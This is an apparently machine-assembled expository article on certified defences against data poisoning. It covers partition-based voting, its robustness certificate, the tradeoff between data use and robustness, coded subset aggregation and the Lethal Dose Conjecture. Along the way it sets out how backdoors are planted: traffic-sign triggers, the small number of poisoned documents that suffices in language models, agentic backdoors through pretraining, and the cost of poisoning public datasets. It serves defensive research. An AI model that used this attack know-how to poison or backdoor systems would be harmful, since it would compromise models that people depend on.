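# Data use against backdoor robustness in defences that vote over models trained on subsets of the data

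## How voting over models trained on parts of the data stops a backdoor

Subset aggregation is a family of defences against data poisoning, the corruption of a machine-learning system through its training data. The defender trains several models, each on a different part of the data, and combines their predictions, usually by majority vote. An attacker who controls a few training examples then affects only a few of the models, and the others outvote them. But each model is less accurate because it learns from less data, and a defender who wants to withstand more attackers usually has to give each model even less. Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, described this as a "fundamental tradeoff" between using the data and resisting backdoors. Whether the tradeoff is fundamental depends first on how the vote works.

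### Poisoning and backdoors

Large training sets contain a lot of material that the developer neither wrote nor checked, such as web pages, photographs and users' uploads. Anyone who can add to that material can poison it. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and the developer notices when the model fails its tests. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoned training data and that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. It is harder to find because the model behaves normally on every other input.

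In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a network that finds U.S. traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified ordinary signs about as well as one trained without the altered copies, with an average accuracy of 89.3% against 90.0%. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

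This network would pass a test on ordinary photographs, because none of them shows the yellow square. Qiao and colleagues describe the training as learning two tasks together, a main task of classifying normal inputs and a side task of responding to the trigger. Some training methods for collaborative systems discard abnormal contributions, which can guarantee that the model learns the main task but not that it fails to learn the side task.

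The attacker also needs little data. A trigger is a distinctive pattern that always appears with the same label. The pattern hardly ever occurs in clean data, so few clean examples contradict this association. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition systems without knowing the model or seeing its training set. Adding about 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 clean ones gave a success rate above 90%.

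For language models the share of poisoned data can be smaller still. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size 100 poisoned documents were too few but 250 were enough, which for the largest model was 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a bigger training set does not weaken the attack. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage of training to plant a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. Their largest model still showed some effect when the share was 0.0005%.

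Adding this much poisoned data to a public dataset is cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of roughly $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images.

Defenders have searched for poisoned samples by looking for unusual activity inside the network, or tried to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. According to Qiao and colleagues, these methods work against several classical attacks but fail against some newer ones. Those failures are the main reason to want a proof of robustness that holds whatever the poison looks like.

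### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives such a proof for an attacker who can insert and delete training samples at will. The defence first divides the data into m groups, one for each model.

A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number, divides the training set into groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by m and use the remainder as the group number. With 50 groups, an image whose pixels add up to 1,234,567 goes to group 17. The groups form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together contain the whole training set. Each sample's group depends on that sample alone. This matters because if the defender instead assigned samples to groups in turn, an attacker could insert one sample at the front, shift every later sample by one place and so change every group at once.

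Next, the defender trains one model on each group. Training must be deterministic, so that the same group always produces the same model. Otherwise, the output of a model whose group the attacker never touched might change by chance, and an exact guarantee would be impossible. Neural networks normally start from random weights and process their data in random order, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples within each group and fix the random seed.

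At test time each model labels the input, and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the class with the smaller index.

An attacker might try to steer samples into particular groups by adjusting their pixels. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, replace the plain pixel sum with a randomly weighted one, which is harder to manipulate. The guarantee holds even without this precaution, because it already allows for an attacker who places every poisoned sample in the most damaging group.

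### Deriving the certificate

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated number of samples. The proof compares how two ensembles vote on a single test input, one trained on clean data and the other on the same data after an attacker has inserted or deleted t samples. Each of those samples belongs to one group, so at most t groups differ between the two training sets. The other models, of which there are at least m − t, are identical in both ensembles and cast the same votes.

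Suppose the winning class has a votes in the first ensemble and some rival class has b. The most harmful thing a changed model can do is switch from the winner to the rival. The winner loses a vote and the rival gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. (A model that previously voted for a third class and now joins the rival closes the gap by only one.) After t changes the winner still has at least a − t votes, and the rival has at most b + t. The winner therefore survives as long as

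a − t ≥ b + t + e,

where e is 1 if the rival has the smaller class number and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Rearranging gives the certificate:

t ≤ (a − b − e) / 2, rounded down.

The condition must hold for every rival class, so the most dangerous rival sets the limit.

For example, if 50 traffic-sign models classify a photograph, 34 might vote for "stop", 10 for "speed limit" and 6 for "warning". The gap between the top two classes is 24, and ties go to the class with the smaller number. If "stop" has the smaller number, the certificate is 24/2 = 12, because 12 models switching from "stop" to "speed limit" would produce a 22–22 tie that "stop" wins. A thirteenth switch would make "stop" lose 21 to 23. If "speed limit" has the smaller number, the certificate is 23/2, rounded down to 11, because a twelfth switch would produce a tie that "stop" loses. The warning class is too far behind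 to affect the result.

These figures count insertions and deletions. Altering an existing sample counts as both, because it removes the old version from one group and may add the new version to another. A certificate of 12 therefore covers 12 added samples but only 6 altered ones.

In practice the defender has only the dataset that may contain poison. The certificate still works because the argument also applies in reverse, from the poisoned dataset to the clean one. The defender counts the votes of the ensemble in use and applies the formula. If the attacker changed no more samples than the resulting number, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same label. The defender has to assume how many samples the attacker changed, because that number cannot be determined from the votes.

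The largest possible certificate is m/2, or 25 when 50 models all agree, but real ensembles fall well short of this. Each certificate applies to a single input, so researchers summarise a defence by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, Levine and Feizi used 50 groups and certified at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. This measure favours the attacker by allowing a different nine changes for each test image. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same vote margin to generated text and also bounds the damage that one fixed budget of poison can do across a collection of inputs.

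### How much of the data each model sees

The defence has a drawback, which is that each model learns from only part of the data. Let n be the number of contributors, meaning sources of training data that are each wholly honest or wholly hostile, and let each model learn from r of them. Qiao and colleagues call the ratio u = r/n data utilisation. If all contribute equally, u is the share of the data that each model sees. With m disjoint groups of equal size, u is 1/m.

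How many groups does it take to withstand t attackers? Assume the most favourable case, in which every clean model, meaning one whose group contains no attacker's data, votes for the correct label. The attackers do best to sit in t different groups and turn all t models towards the same wrong label. The correct label then has m − t votes and the wrong one has t. To win without relying on the tie rule, the correct label needs m − t > t, so there must be at least 2t + 1 groups. It follows that

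u ≤ 1/(2t + 1),

which is the limit that Qiao and colleagues give for majority voting. The last column of the table applies it to a training set the size of CIFAR-10.

| Attackers tolerated (t) | Groups needed (2t + 1) | Highest data utilisation (u) | Images per model, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33.3% | about 16,700 |
| 5 | 11 | 9.1% | about 4,500 |
| 10 | 21 | 4.8% | about 2,400 |

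Protecting against a single attacker already leaves each model with only a third of the data. Real ensembles leave each model with even less for the same protection, because clean models disagree. The 50 traffic-sign models each saw 2% of the data and tolerated at most 12 poisoned samples. Twenty-five unanimous models would have tolerated the same number with 4% each.

Adding groups can weaken the certificate. Smaller groups produce less accurate models, whose votes are more divided, and this narrows the gap in votes on which the certificate depends. When Levine and Feizi went from 50 groups to 250 on CIFAR-10, the number of insertions or deletions they could certify for half of the test images fell from nine to five.

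Statisticians who build ensembles only for accuracy have long trained the models on random, overlapping subsets to make predictions more stable, and Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each model half of the data. With subsets that large, one poisoned sample would reach about half of the models, and the vote would give no protection. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) showed that overlap can still help when subsets are smaller, but the tension between data use and robustness is simplest when the subsets are disjoint.

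### Contributors and single samples

The certificate counted samples and data utilisation counted contributors, but the same proof covers both. Levine and Feizi sort individual samples into groups, while Qiao and colleagues sort the users of a collaborative training system, each of whom may hold a large part of the data and change it at will. The proof requires only that each unit of poisoning reaches a single group, so a contributor can be a person or a single image. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the certificate to any set of objects that an attacker may poison, including the linked nodes of a network, provided that poisoning one object affects only one group.

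The value of t depends on whether the defender groups the data by user or by image. Suppose 100 users supply 500 images each and one user is hostile. If the defender groups the data by user, all 500 hostile images land in the same group, so t is 1 and three groups are enough. If the defender hashes each image separately, the hostile images scatter, t is 500, and a guarantee against all of them takes 1,001 groups of about 50 images each. But grouping by user allows no more groups than there are users, and a person who opens 20 accounts counts as 20 attackers.

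The authorship of text scraped from the web is often unclear, so the single document may be the only workable unit for dividing the data. A guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would then need at least 501 groups, each with less than 0.2% of the data.

Qiao and colleagues count only attackers who cooperate on the same trigger, so if several independent groups attack at once, t is the size of the largest group. They assume that separate backdoors do not interfere, meaning that a model poisoned with one trigger should still give the correct output when an input contains a different one.

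### What the guarantee means for a trigger

The certificate compares two ensembles on the same input, which for a backdoor already carries the trigger. If the attacker stays within the certified number, a stop sign with a yellow square receives the label that the unpoisoned ensemble would have given the same marked sign. The certificate for the bare sign does not carry over, because the square may make a few clean models misclassify the sign, which would narrow the vote gap. The defender therefore has to count the votes again on the marked sign.

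This protection is useful when the trigger has little effect on a clean model's output, as is often the case. In one version of Gu and colleagues' attack, the yellow square led to a random wrong label. Their clean network correctly classified 90.0% of signs without the square and 82.0% of signs with it, while the backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with it. Restoring the clean model's answer would undo nearly all of that damage. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean models never produced the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained the trigger.

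Some patterns, however, fool models that nobody has poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", fixed alterations that push many inputs towards a wrong label. One of these, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels covering less than 1% of the image, made a clean model assign the wrong target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If most of the clean models in an ensemble share such a weakness, the vote will return the wrong label and the defence will certify it.

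Models trained on separate data may still be fooled by the same pattern. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested traffic-sign patches that work without poisoning the training data. Patches designed against one recognition network also fooled others in up to 74.0% of cases, although patches made for the other networks mostly failed against one of the four.

Researchers classify the defence in different ways. A comparison table in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists Deep Partition Aggregation as protecting against poisoning but not against backdoors. Wang and Feizi count backdoors among the attacks it covers, on the stated assumption that the trigger fails when the attacker has poisoned no data. The two descriptions are compatible because the vote removes the influence of a limited amount of poisoned data, and an attacker whose patch already works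 on clean models does not need to poison any.

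## The view that no choice of subsets escapes the tradeoff

With disjoint groups and a majority vote, a defender who wants to withstand t attackers can train each model on at most 1/(2t + 1) of the data. Qiao and colleagues beat that limit by letting the subsets overlap and replacing the vote with a decoder, a procedure that can recover the right label even when most of the models give the wrong one. Each model can then train on half the data or more. But the number of models needed grows so quickly that they concluded no choice of subsets could combine high data utilisation with resistance to a large share of attackers.

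### Subsets as a table of zeros and ones

Any choice of subsets can be written as a table with one row for each model and one column for each contributor. An entry is 1 if the model learns from that contributor and 0 if it does not. Qiao and colleagues call this table a code, because choosing a good one resembles a problem in coding theory, the study of how to arrange messages so that a receiver can correct errors. Each row sums to r, the number of contributors that the model learns from, and the ones in a column show which models learn from that contributor.

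Here are two codes for three models and six contributors:

| Model | Partition | Overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| B | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

In a partition, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, every column contains a single 1 because each contributor belongs to one group. Random subsets of equal size give every row the same number of ones, in random columns. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) combined random subsets with a majority vote and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

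Both codes in the table use three models and can stop one attacker. But each model learns from two of the six contributors in the partition and four in the overlapping code, so data utilisation rises from 33% to 67%.

### One attacker, worked by hand

Suppose contributor 3 is hostile and wants the models to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. In the partition, only model B trains on this contributor's data. The marked sign gets two votes for "stop" and one for "speed limit", so the majority is right. In the overlapping code, models A and C both train on the contributor's data, and "speed limit" wins by two votes to one.

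The defender can still find the right label by working out which contributors could have caused this split. If the true label is "stop", the attacker spoiled A and C but not B. Contributors 3 and 4 both fit, since each reaches exactly those two models. If the true label is "speed limit", the attacker spoiled only B, but no contributor reaches B alone, so the label must be "stop". Every contributor in this code reaches exactly two of the three models, so when there is a single attacker, the model that disagrees with the other two is always right.

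This reasoning depends on two assumptions about the attack. The first, which Qiao and colleagues call independence, is that if a backdoor takes hold in a model trained on everyone's data, it also takes hold in any model whose subset includes the attacker, whatever else the subset contains. The second, determinism, is that the same image with the same trigger always ends up in the same class, chosen by the attacker. Determinism ensures that all the spoiled models give the same wrong label even when there are ten classes instead of two. If the clean models are also accurate, only two labels appear among the outputs, and the defender can reason as above.

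Defenders do not usually rely on independence. The certificate in Deep Partition Aggregation holds even if attackers spoil only some of the models they reach, whereas the decoder works only if they spoil every one. A backdoor that took hold in only one of contributor 3's two models would mislead the decoder.

### Detecting, correcting and tracking

When several attackers share a trigger, they spoil every model trained on data from at least one of them. To find these models in the table, the defender combines the attackers' columns into one that has a 1 wherever any of them has a 1. Qiao and colleagues use these combined columns to define three kinds of code, each for up to t attackers.

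- A *detection code* reveals that an attack is happening. Every contributor must reach at least one model, and no group of up to t contributors may reach all of them. At least one clean model then disagrees with the spoiled ones.
- A *correction code* also recovers the true label. For this, no two groups of up to t contributors may reach exactly opposite sets of models. If they did, the same split could mean that one group had attacked with "speed limit" as its target or that the other had attacked with "stop".
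- A *tracking code* also identifies the attackers, so no two groups may reach the same set of models. The overlapping code above fails this condition because contributors 3 and 4 have identical columns.

Adding just one model trained on all contributors' data turns any detection code into a correction code. Suppose there are two contributors and two models, each trained on a different contributor's data. A single attacker makes the models disagree, but the defender cannot tell which is right. A third model trained on both contributors' data has learned from the attacker, whichever contributor that is. During an attack it therefore outputs the target class, so the other label given by the first two models is the true one.

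For tracking, Qiao and colleagues borrow from group testing, a way of finding a few infected people by testing mixed samples instead of each person's. They place a correction code on top of a table from that field in which every group of up to t columns has its own combined pattern. Such tables typically need a number of rows proportional to t² log n, so tracking stays practical when there are many contributors but few attackers. *FedGT* (2023) later used group testing with overlapping groups to find malicious participants in federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data.

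### The lower bound on the number of models

If the attackers reach every model, every model outputs the target class on a triggered input. The defender then cannot distinguish a unanimous vote for the wrong label from a unanimous vote for the right one. At least one model must therefore be clean, whichever t contributors are hostile. Every decoder requires this detection condition, so correction and tracking need at least as many models as detection.

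A model that learns from r contributors leaves out n − r of them. It can be clean only if it leaves out all t attackers, so n has to be at least t + r. The main theorem deals with the tightest case, n = t + r, and gives the minimum number of models as

m ≥ C(t + r, t) = (t + r)! / (t! r!),

which is the number of ways to choose t contributors out of t + r.

The proof is a counting argument. Each model learns from at least r contributors, so it leaves out at most t. When there are t attackers, a model that leaves out fewer than t contributors is never clean, and a second model trained on the same subset adds nothing, so the defender can discard both kinds. Each remaining model leaves out exactly t contributors and is clean only if those t are the attackers. If there are fewer than C(t + r, t) such models, there is some set of t contributors that no model leaves out entirely, so every model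 trains on data from at least one of them. The defender therefore needs a separate model for every possible set of t attackers. It also follows that the smallest code contains every subset of r contributors exactly once, and is unique up to reordering its rows and columns.

With two attackers and two contributors per model, n is 4 and the minimum is C(4, 2) = 6 models, one for each pair of contributors.

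| Model | Contributor 1 | Contributor 2 | Contributor 3 | Contributor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Qiao and colleagues build these codes recursively, by deciding what to do with one contributor and then filling in the rest from smaller codes. Models A, B and C include contributor 1 and need one more from the remaining three. Those three columns are the code for t = 2 and r = 1. Models D, E and F leave out contributor 1, so they may leave out only one of the others, and their remaining columns are the code for t = 1 and r = 2. The sizes add up as in Pascal's triangle:

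C(t + r, t) = C(t + r − 1, t) + C(t + r − 1, t − 1).

Here that is 3 + 3 = 6.

When r is greater than 1, the minimal detection code is already a correction code. When r is 1, the defender has to add a model trained on all contributors' data, which brings the total to t + 2 models. In the six-model code, a single attacker produces a three–three split. If the attacker is contributor 1, models A, B and C give the wrong label. These three have a contributor in common and D, E and F do not, so the defender knows to reject the label from A, B and C. Two attackers can affect five of the six models, and the defender must then accept the sixth model's label over that of the other five. This system withstands two attackers while training each model on half of the data, whereas disjoint groups with a majority vote would allow each model only a fifth.

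### How the number of models grows

A defender rarely faces four contributors of whom two are hostile, but the same code can serve a larger group. Replace each contributor with a bundle of three whose data always goes to the same models. Each of the six models now learns from six of the 12 contributors. Two attackers belong to at most two of the four bundles, so they reach no more models than two attackers did among the original four. In the table, this means repeating columns. Qiao and colleagues give a recipe for any n. It may use more models than necessary when the numbers do not divide evenly, but finding the best code is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for all cases.

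As the number of contributors grows, the number of models needed for correction stays constant if the number of attackers and the data utilisation are fixed. It grows linearly if the share of attackers and the number of contributors per model are fixed, and exponentially if the share of attackers and the data utilisation are fixed. The table applies the recipe to some examples.

| Held fixed | n | t | r | u | Models |
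|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t and u | 20 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 |
| t and u | 200 | 2 | 100 | 50% | 6 |
| t/n and r | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9% | 12 |
| t/n and r | 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 0.9% | 102 |
| t/n and u | 50 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 252 |
| t/n and u | 100 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 184,756 |
| t/n and u | 200 | 20 | 100 | 50% | about 138 billion |

(The recipe gives linear growth only while r is no larger than about n/t, as it is here. Above that, the number of models rises as a higher power of n.)

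The last three rows are central to the argument. In each, a tenth of the contributors are hostile and every model learns from half of the data. Doubling the number of contributors from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of models by about 750,000. Qiao and colleagues write that "there is no scalable solution" for a defender who wants both ratios to be high.

Their theorem covers only n = t + r. For larger n, repeating columns gives a sufficient number of models, but a better arrangement might need fewer. Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, need the same property to protect individuals' privacy, and their bounds show that the number of models grows exponentially for every arrangement.

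The number of models needed grows fastest when the defender treats every training sample as a separate contributor, because t is then large. With 100 poisoned samples, the recipe needs 102 models for each to learn from about 1% of the data. Raising this to 2% takes 5,151 models, and 2.9% takes 176,851. Disjoint groups with a majority vote would need 201 models, each trained on 0.5% of the data. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that with about 10,000 samples and some hundreds of poisoned ones, their method would give much the same solutions as earlier work. Its advantage is in collaborative learning, where a few users each supply a lot of data.

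Training only a random selection of the possible models did not remove the tradeoff for Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), who used a majority vote in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. Even 100 participants taken ten at a time give 1.73 × 10¹³ possible models, so they trained a random 500 and used statistics to estimate how the full set would vote. With 1,000 participants, ten per model, they certified 88% of MNIST test images against 20 hostile participants. Giving each model more participants improved accuracy when there were no attackers, but certified accuracy fell faster as attackers were added, because a larger random subset is more likely to contain one.

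### Decoding when clean models make mistakes

The codes assume that every clean model is right. Real models make errors, so their outputs rarely fall into two distinct groups. Qiao and colleagues therefore use a decoder that compares explanations of the outputs by their probability.

The defender first measures, on validation data, how often each model mistakes each class for each other class. The decoder then considers every combination of a true label, a target class and a set of attackers, and calculates how likely the observed outputs would be. If a model has not learned from any of the supposed attackers, the probability of its output y is its usual rate of giving y for that true label. If it has learned from one of them, the probability is

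S × [1 if y is the target class, otherwise 0] + (1 − S) × (its usual rate of giving y),

where S is the assumed success rate of the backdoor. The decoder multiplies these probabilities across the models and weights the result by how likely an attack is in the first place and how many attackers are likely to take part. It adds up the results for each true label, including the possibility that nobody attacked, and returns the label with the highest total. Setting S below 1 relaxes the independence assumption a little, since the decoder then allows for the backdoor failing in some models by chance.

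### Experiments with 12 and 16 users

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a small four-layer network and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. They split the data among 12 users for the correction experiments and 16 for tracking. One to three attackers each poisoned 5% of their own data, using a random 3×3-pixel trigger and a random target class. Users held a similar mix of classes in one setting and increasingly uneven mixes in three others. Uneven mixes put small subsets at a disadvantage, because a model trained on a few users' data may get very few examples of some classes.

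The paper compares six codes for correction. Two are partitions with a majority vote. Two are the paper's own designs. One of these is for four attackers and has 15 models that each learn from four of the 12 users, and the other is for two attackers and has six models that each learn from six users. The last two are random tables with four and six users per model, decoded both by majority vote and with the new decoder.

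The partitions generally had the lowest accuracy without an attack, and they fell further behind as the data became more uneven. Splitting can reduce accuracy far more when the dataset is small. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, dividing a small dataset's labels into 100 groups reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%, although the paper's proposed method generally restored it to between 70% and 80%.

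Under attack, the random subsets did badly with a majority vote once data utilisation exceeded 1/(2t + 1). Replacing the vote with the decoder made the same subsets more robust, so part of the improvement comes from how the outputs are combined rather than how the subsets are chosen. The designed codes still did better than the random subsets, and the difference was largest when each model learned from half of the users. With only six models, a random assignment of users can easily let some attackers reach nearly all of them.

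The decoder slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. Clean models sometimes disagree because one has made an ordinary mistake, and the decoder occasionally misclassified this disagreement as an attack and rejected the correct label.

The same ambiguity explains why the code designed for two attackers reliably stopped only one. Two attackers in different bundles corrupt five of the six models, so the target class gets five votes and the true class gets one. But a single clean model that misclassifies an ordinary image also produces a five-to-one split, and the decoder has no good way to tell the two cases apart. One attacker produces a three–three split, which is seldom due to error alone because three clean models would have to make the same mistake at once. The code for four attackers worked against one, two and three. Even with three attackers in separate bundles, three of its 15 models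 stay clean and their matching votes support each other, whereas a fourth attacker would leave only one clean model.

In practice, a defender therefore has to design for more attackers than expected, which further increases the number of models needed. When each model trains on half of the data, a code for two attackers needs six models, while a code for three needs 20.

The researchers tested the two tracking codes on evenly distributed data. The code designed for a single attacker trained each model on data from at least 11 of the 16 users. It identified the attacker every time on MNIST and 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. With two attackers on MNIST, it identified an average of only 0.29 attackers and flagged 0.71 innocent users. The code designed for two attackers, which used data from at least four users per model, identified an average of 1.99 attackers on MNIST and flagged almost no innocent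 users. On CIFAR-10, it identified 1.72 attackers and flagged 0.26 innocent users. The six correction codes performed close to chance when used for tracking.

These experiments support the codes on a small scale and against ordinary data poisoning. The attackers did not know about the decoder or try to produce backdoors that would work in some models but not others.

### A cost in models and a limit on methods

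In their conclusion, Qiao and colleagues write that they have proved a fundamental tradeoff which "indicates the limitation of all subset aggregation methods". They also state that better codes cannot solve the problem of scale. These claims are broader than the theorem, which gives the minimum number of models a defence must train, store and run to combine data use with robustness when n = t + r.

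A defender who can train enough models can use more of the data without giving up any robustness. With 12 contributors and one attacker, 12 models that each leave out a different contributor satisfy the theorem exactly, and each learns from 92% of the data. For any fixed number of attackers, data utilisation can come as close to 100% as the defender likes, given enough contributors and models. Data use and robustness trade off only when the number of models is limited. Qiao and colleagues recognise this when they suggest reducing the total computation by using many models that each need less of it, or by sharing part of it between models.

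Against many attackers, the difference helps little in practice. Nobody can train 138 billion models, and about five more attackers at the same data utilisation would cancel out a thousandfold cut in the compute needed for each one. This is the best argument for calling the tradeoff fundamental, and it applies however the defender chooses the subsets or combines the outputs. But the proof treats a model as lost if its subset contains even one attacker, so it does not cover a model that could learn from one attacker and still resist the backdoor.

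## The view that the limit lies in learning from poisoned data at all

Qiao and colleagues' bound is on the number of models, so a defender with unlimited computing power could avoid it. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit that no amount of computing would remove. They conjecture that if the best training method needs s clean samples to classify an input accurately, no defence learning from N samples can tolerate more than about N/s poisoned ones. The limit would apply to a single model trained on all the data as much as to a vote. If they are right, subset aggregation gives up data because learning from poisoned data is hard, and choosing the subsets more cleverly could gain little.

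### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A learner here is any procedure that turns a training set into a classifier, including complete defences such as Deep Partition Aggregation as well as ordinary training. The conjecture has two parts and concerns one test input at a time, x₀, whose most likely label is y₀.

- Let s be the smallest number of clean samples with which some plausible learner gives x₀ the label y₀ with probability at least τ, a fixed target such as 90%.
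- Then for every N and every plausible learner, an attacker can push the probability of y₀ down to 1/k or less, where k is the number of classes. On average this takes no more than a constant times N/s changes to the training set.

Random guessing would achieve a probability of 1/k. Nobody has specified the constant, but the conjecture would have no content if the constant grew with N or s.

Wang and colleagues treat each input separately because some inputs are harder to classify than others. A handwritten 1 is easier to recognise than an 8, so a model should need fewer samples to learn it, and an attacker should need more poisoned samples to make the model misclassify it.

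Their attacker knows the distribution that the clean data come from, can choose an attack to suit the defence, and can both insert and remove samples. Relabelling a sample counts as two changes, as in the certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation.

The conjecture would be trivially false without the word "plausible". A program that labels every image "stop" is right about every stop sign, yet it needs no training data and no poison can affect it. Wang and colleagues therefore admit only learners whose output depends on the data in a sensible way, which they define separately for each task. In the simplest task, swapping two labels throughout the training set must swap the probabilities of those labels in the prediction. If a learner calls a cat picture "0" with probability 70% when the training cats are labelled 0 and the dogs 1, it must call the picture "1" with probability 70% when those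 labels are swapped. Applying the conjecture to a new task requires deciding which learners to admit, and that choice can change both s and the lethal dose.

The intuition behind N/s is that if N/s of the N samples are poisoned, then s samples drawn at random contain one poisoned sample on average, so a learner that needs s samples cannot rely on getting a clean set. But this argument only covers a learner that uses s samples. A learner with all N has more information, and showing that it would also fail takes a different argument.

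### Two distributions that look alike

Suppose the training data could come from either of two distributions, U and V, and the right label for x₀ is "stop" under U and "speed limit" under V. A learner can label x₀ correctly in both cases only if the distribution can be identified from the training data.

The total variation distance between U and V, written δ, is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. For two coins that land heads 55% and 45% of the time, δ is 0.10.

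Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about this distance, both using a coupling, which draws samples from U and V in matched pairs. The two coins can be coupled by drawing a single random number between 0 and 1. The first coin shows heads if the number is below 0.55, and the second if it is below 0.45. Each coin has the right odds, and the two disagree only when the number falls between 0.45 and 0.55, which happens 10% of the time. Any two distributions can be coupled so that the paired samples differ with probability exactly δ.

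**Clean data.** Apply any yes-or-no test to s samples. The probability of "yes" under U can exceed the probability under V by at most sδ. The reason is that each of the s pairs differs with probability δ, so the chance that any pair differs is at most sδ, and if none differs the test has the same data to work on in both cases. A test whose two probabilities differ by τ therefore needs

s ≥ τ/δ.

An attacker can poison N samples from U by replacing each one with its partner from V. On average, this changes only δN of the samples, and the result has exactly the distribution of N honest samples from V.

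A defence cannot detect this attack, because the poisoned set is also an ordinary training set for a case in which "speed limit" is the right label. Any defence that would be right in that case is wrong here, so neither a better decoder nor billions of extra models would help. Qiao and colleagues' decoder avoids this problem only by assuming that every spoiled model outputs the attacker's label and every clean model outputs the true one.

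Learning takes at least about 1/δ samples, and poisoning takes at most about δN. This upper limit matches the conjecture's N/s only if s is no larger than the order of 1/δ, but the theorem on clean data gives only a minimum for s. If telling U from V takes far more than 1/δ samples, then N/s is much smaller than δN, and the two theorems don't show that so few poisoned samples would be enough.

### A case with a complete proof

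The gap closes in the task that Wang and colleagues call bijection uncovering. There are k kinds of object, each with its own label. The learner can already tell the kinds apart perfectly and only has to learn which label belongs to which kind. Each training sample pairs a random kind with its correct label. This is the easiest form of classification, similar to starting from a pretrained network that already groups the images correctly but lacks their labels.

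Take the clean case first. If x₀ appears among the s samples, the learner can read off its label. The probability that it does not appear is (1 − 1/k)^s. Suppose that x₀ is missing and some other kind is missing too. Swapping the two absent labels would leave the training set unchanged, so a plausible learner has to give them equal probability, and the correct one gets at most a half. Given that x₀ is missing, any particular other kind is missing with probability (1 − 1/(k − 1))^s. The product of the two probabilities simplifies to (1 − 2/k)^s, and so

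accuracy ≤ 1 − ½(1 − 2/k)^s.

By this formula, 90% accuracy with 100 kinds takes at least 80 samples. A learner that remembers every label it has seen reaches 90% with 230 samples, because x₀ has a 90% chance of appearing among them. The true s lies between these two figures, which both grow in proportion to k.

Any learner's probabilities for the k labels add up to 1, so if it gives y₀ more than 1/k, it must give some other label y₁ less than 1/k. The attacker swaps y₀ and y₁ throughout the training set. A plausible learner must then give y₀ the probability it used to give y₁, which is no better than chance. On average, 2N/k samples carry one of the two labels. With 10,000 samples and 100 labels, the attacker relabels about 200 samples, which amounts to 400 insertions and removals, while N/s lies between 43 and 125. The attack needs a few times N/s changes, and that ratio stays bounded however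 many labels there are.

Wang and colleagues prove a second case, instance memorisation, at the opposite extreme of difficulty. The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise them. With q possible inputs, it needs on the order of q samples for x₀ to appear among them. An attacker who deletes every copy of x₀, about N/q samples, removes all information about its label.

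The third case is more like real data. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the right label for x₀ is the class with the nearest centre. Let d be the difference between x₀'s distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two such clouds whose centres are d apart. The attacker shifts the second-nearest cloud towards x₀ just far enough to make it the nearest, which means altering a share Δ of that class, or about ΔN/k samples. For the clean case, the paper proves that s is at least on the order of k/Δ.

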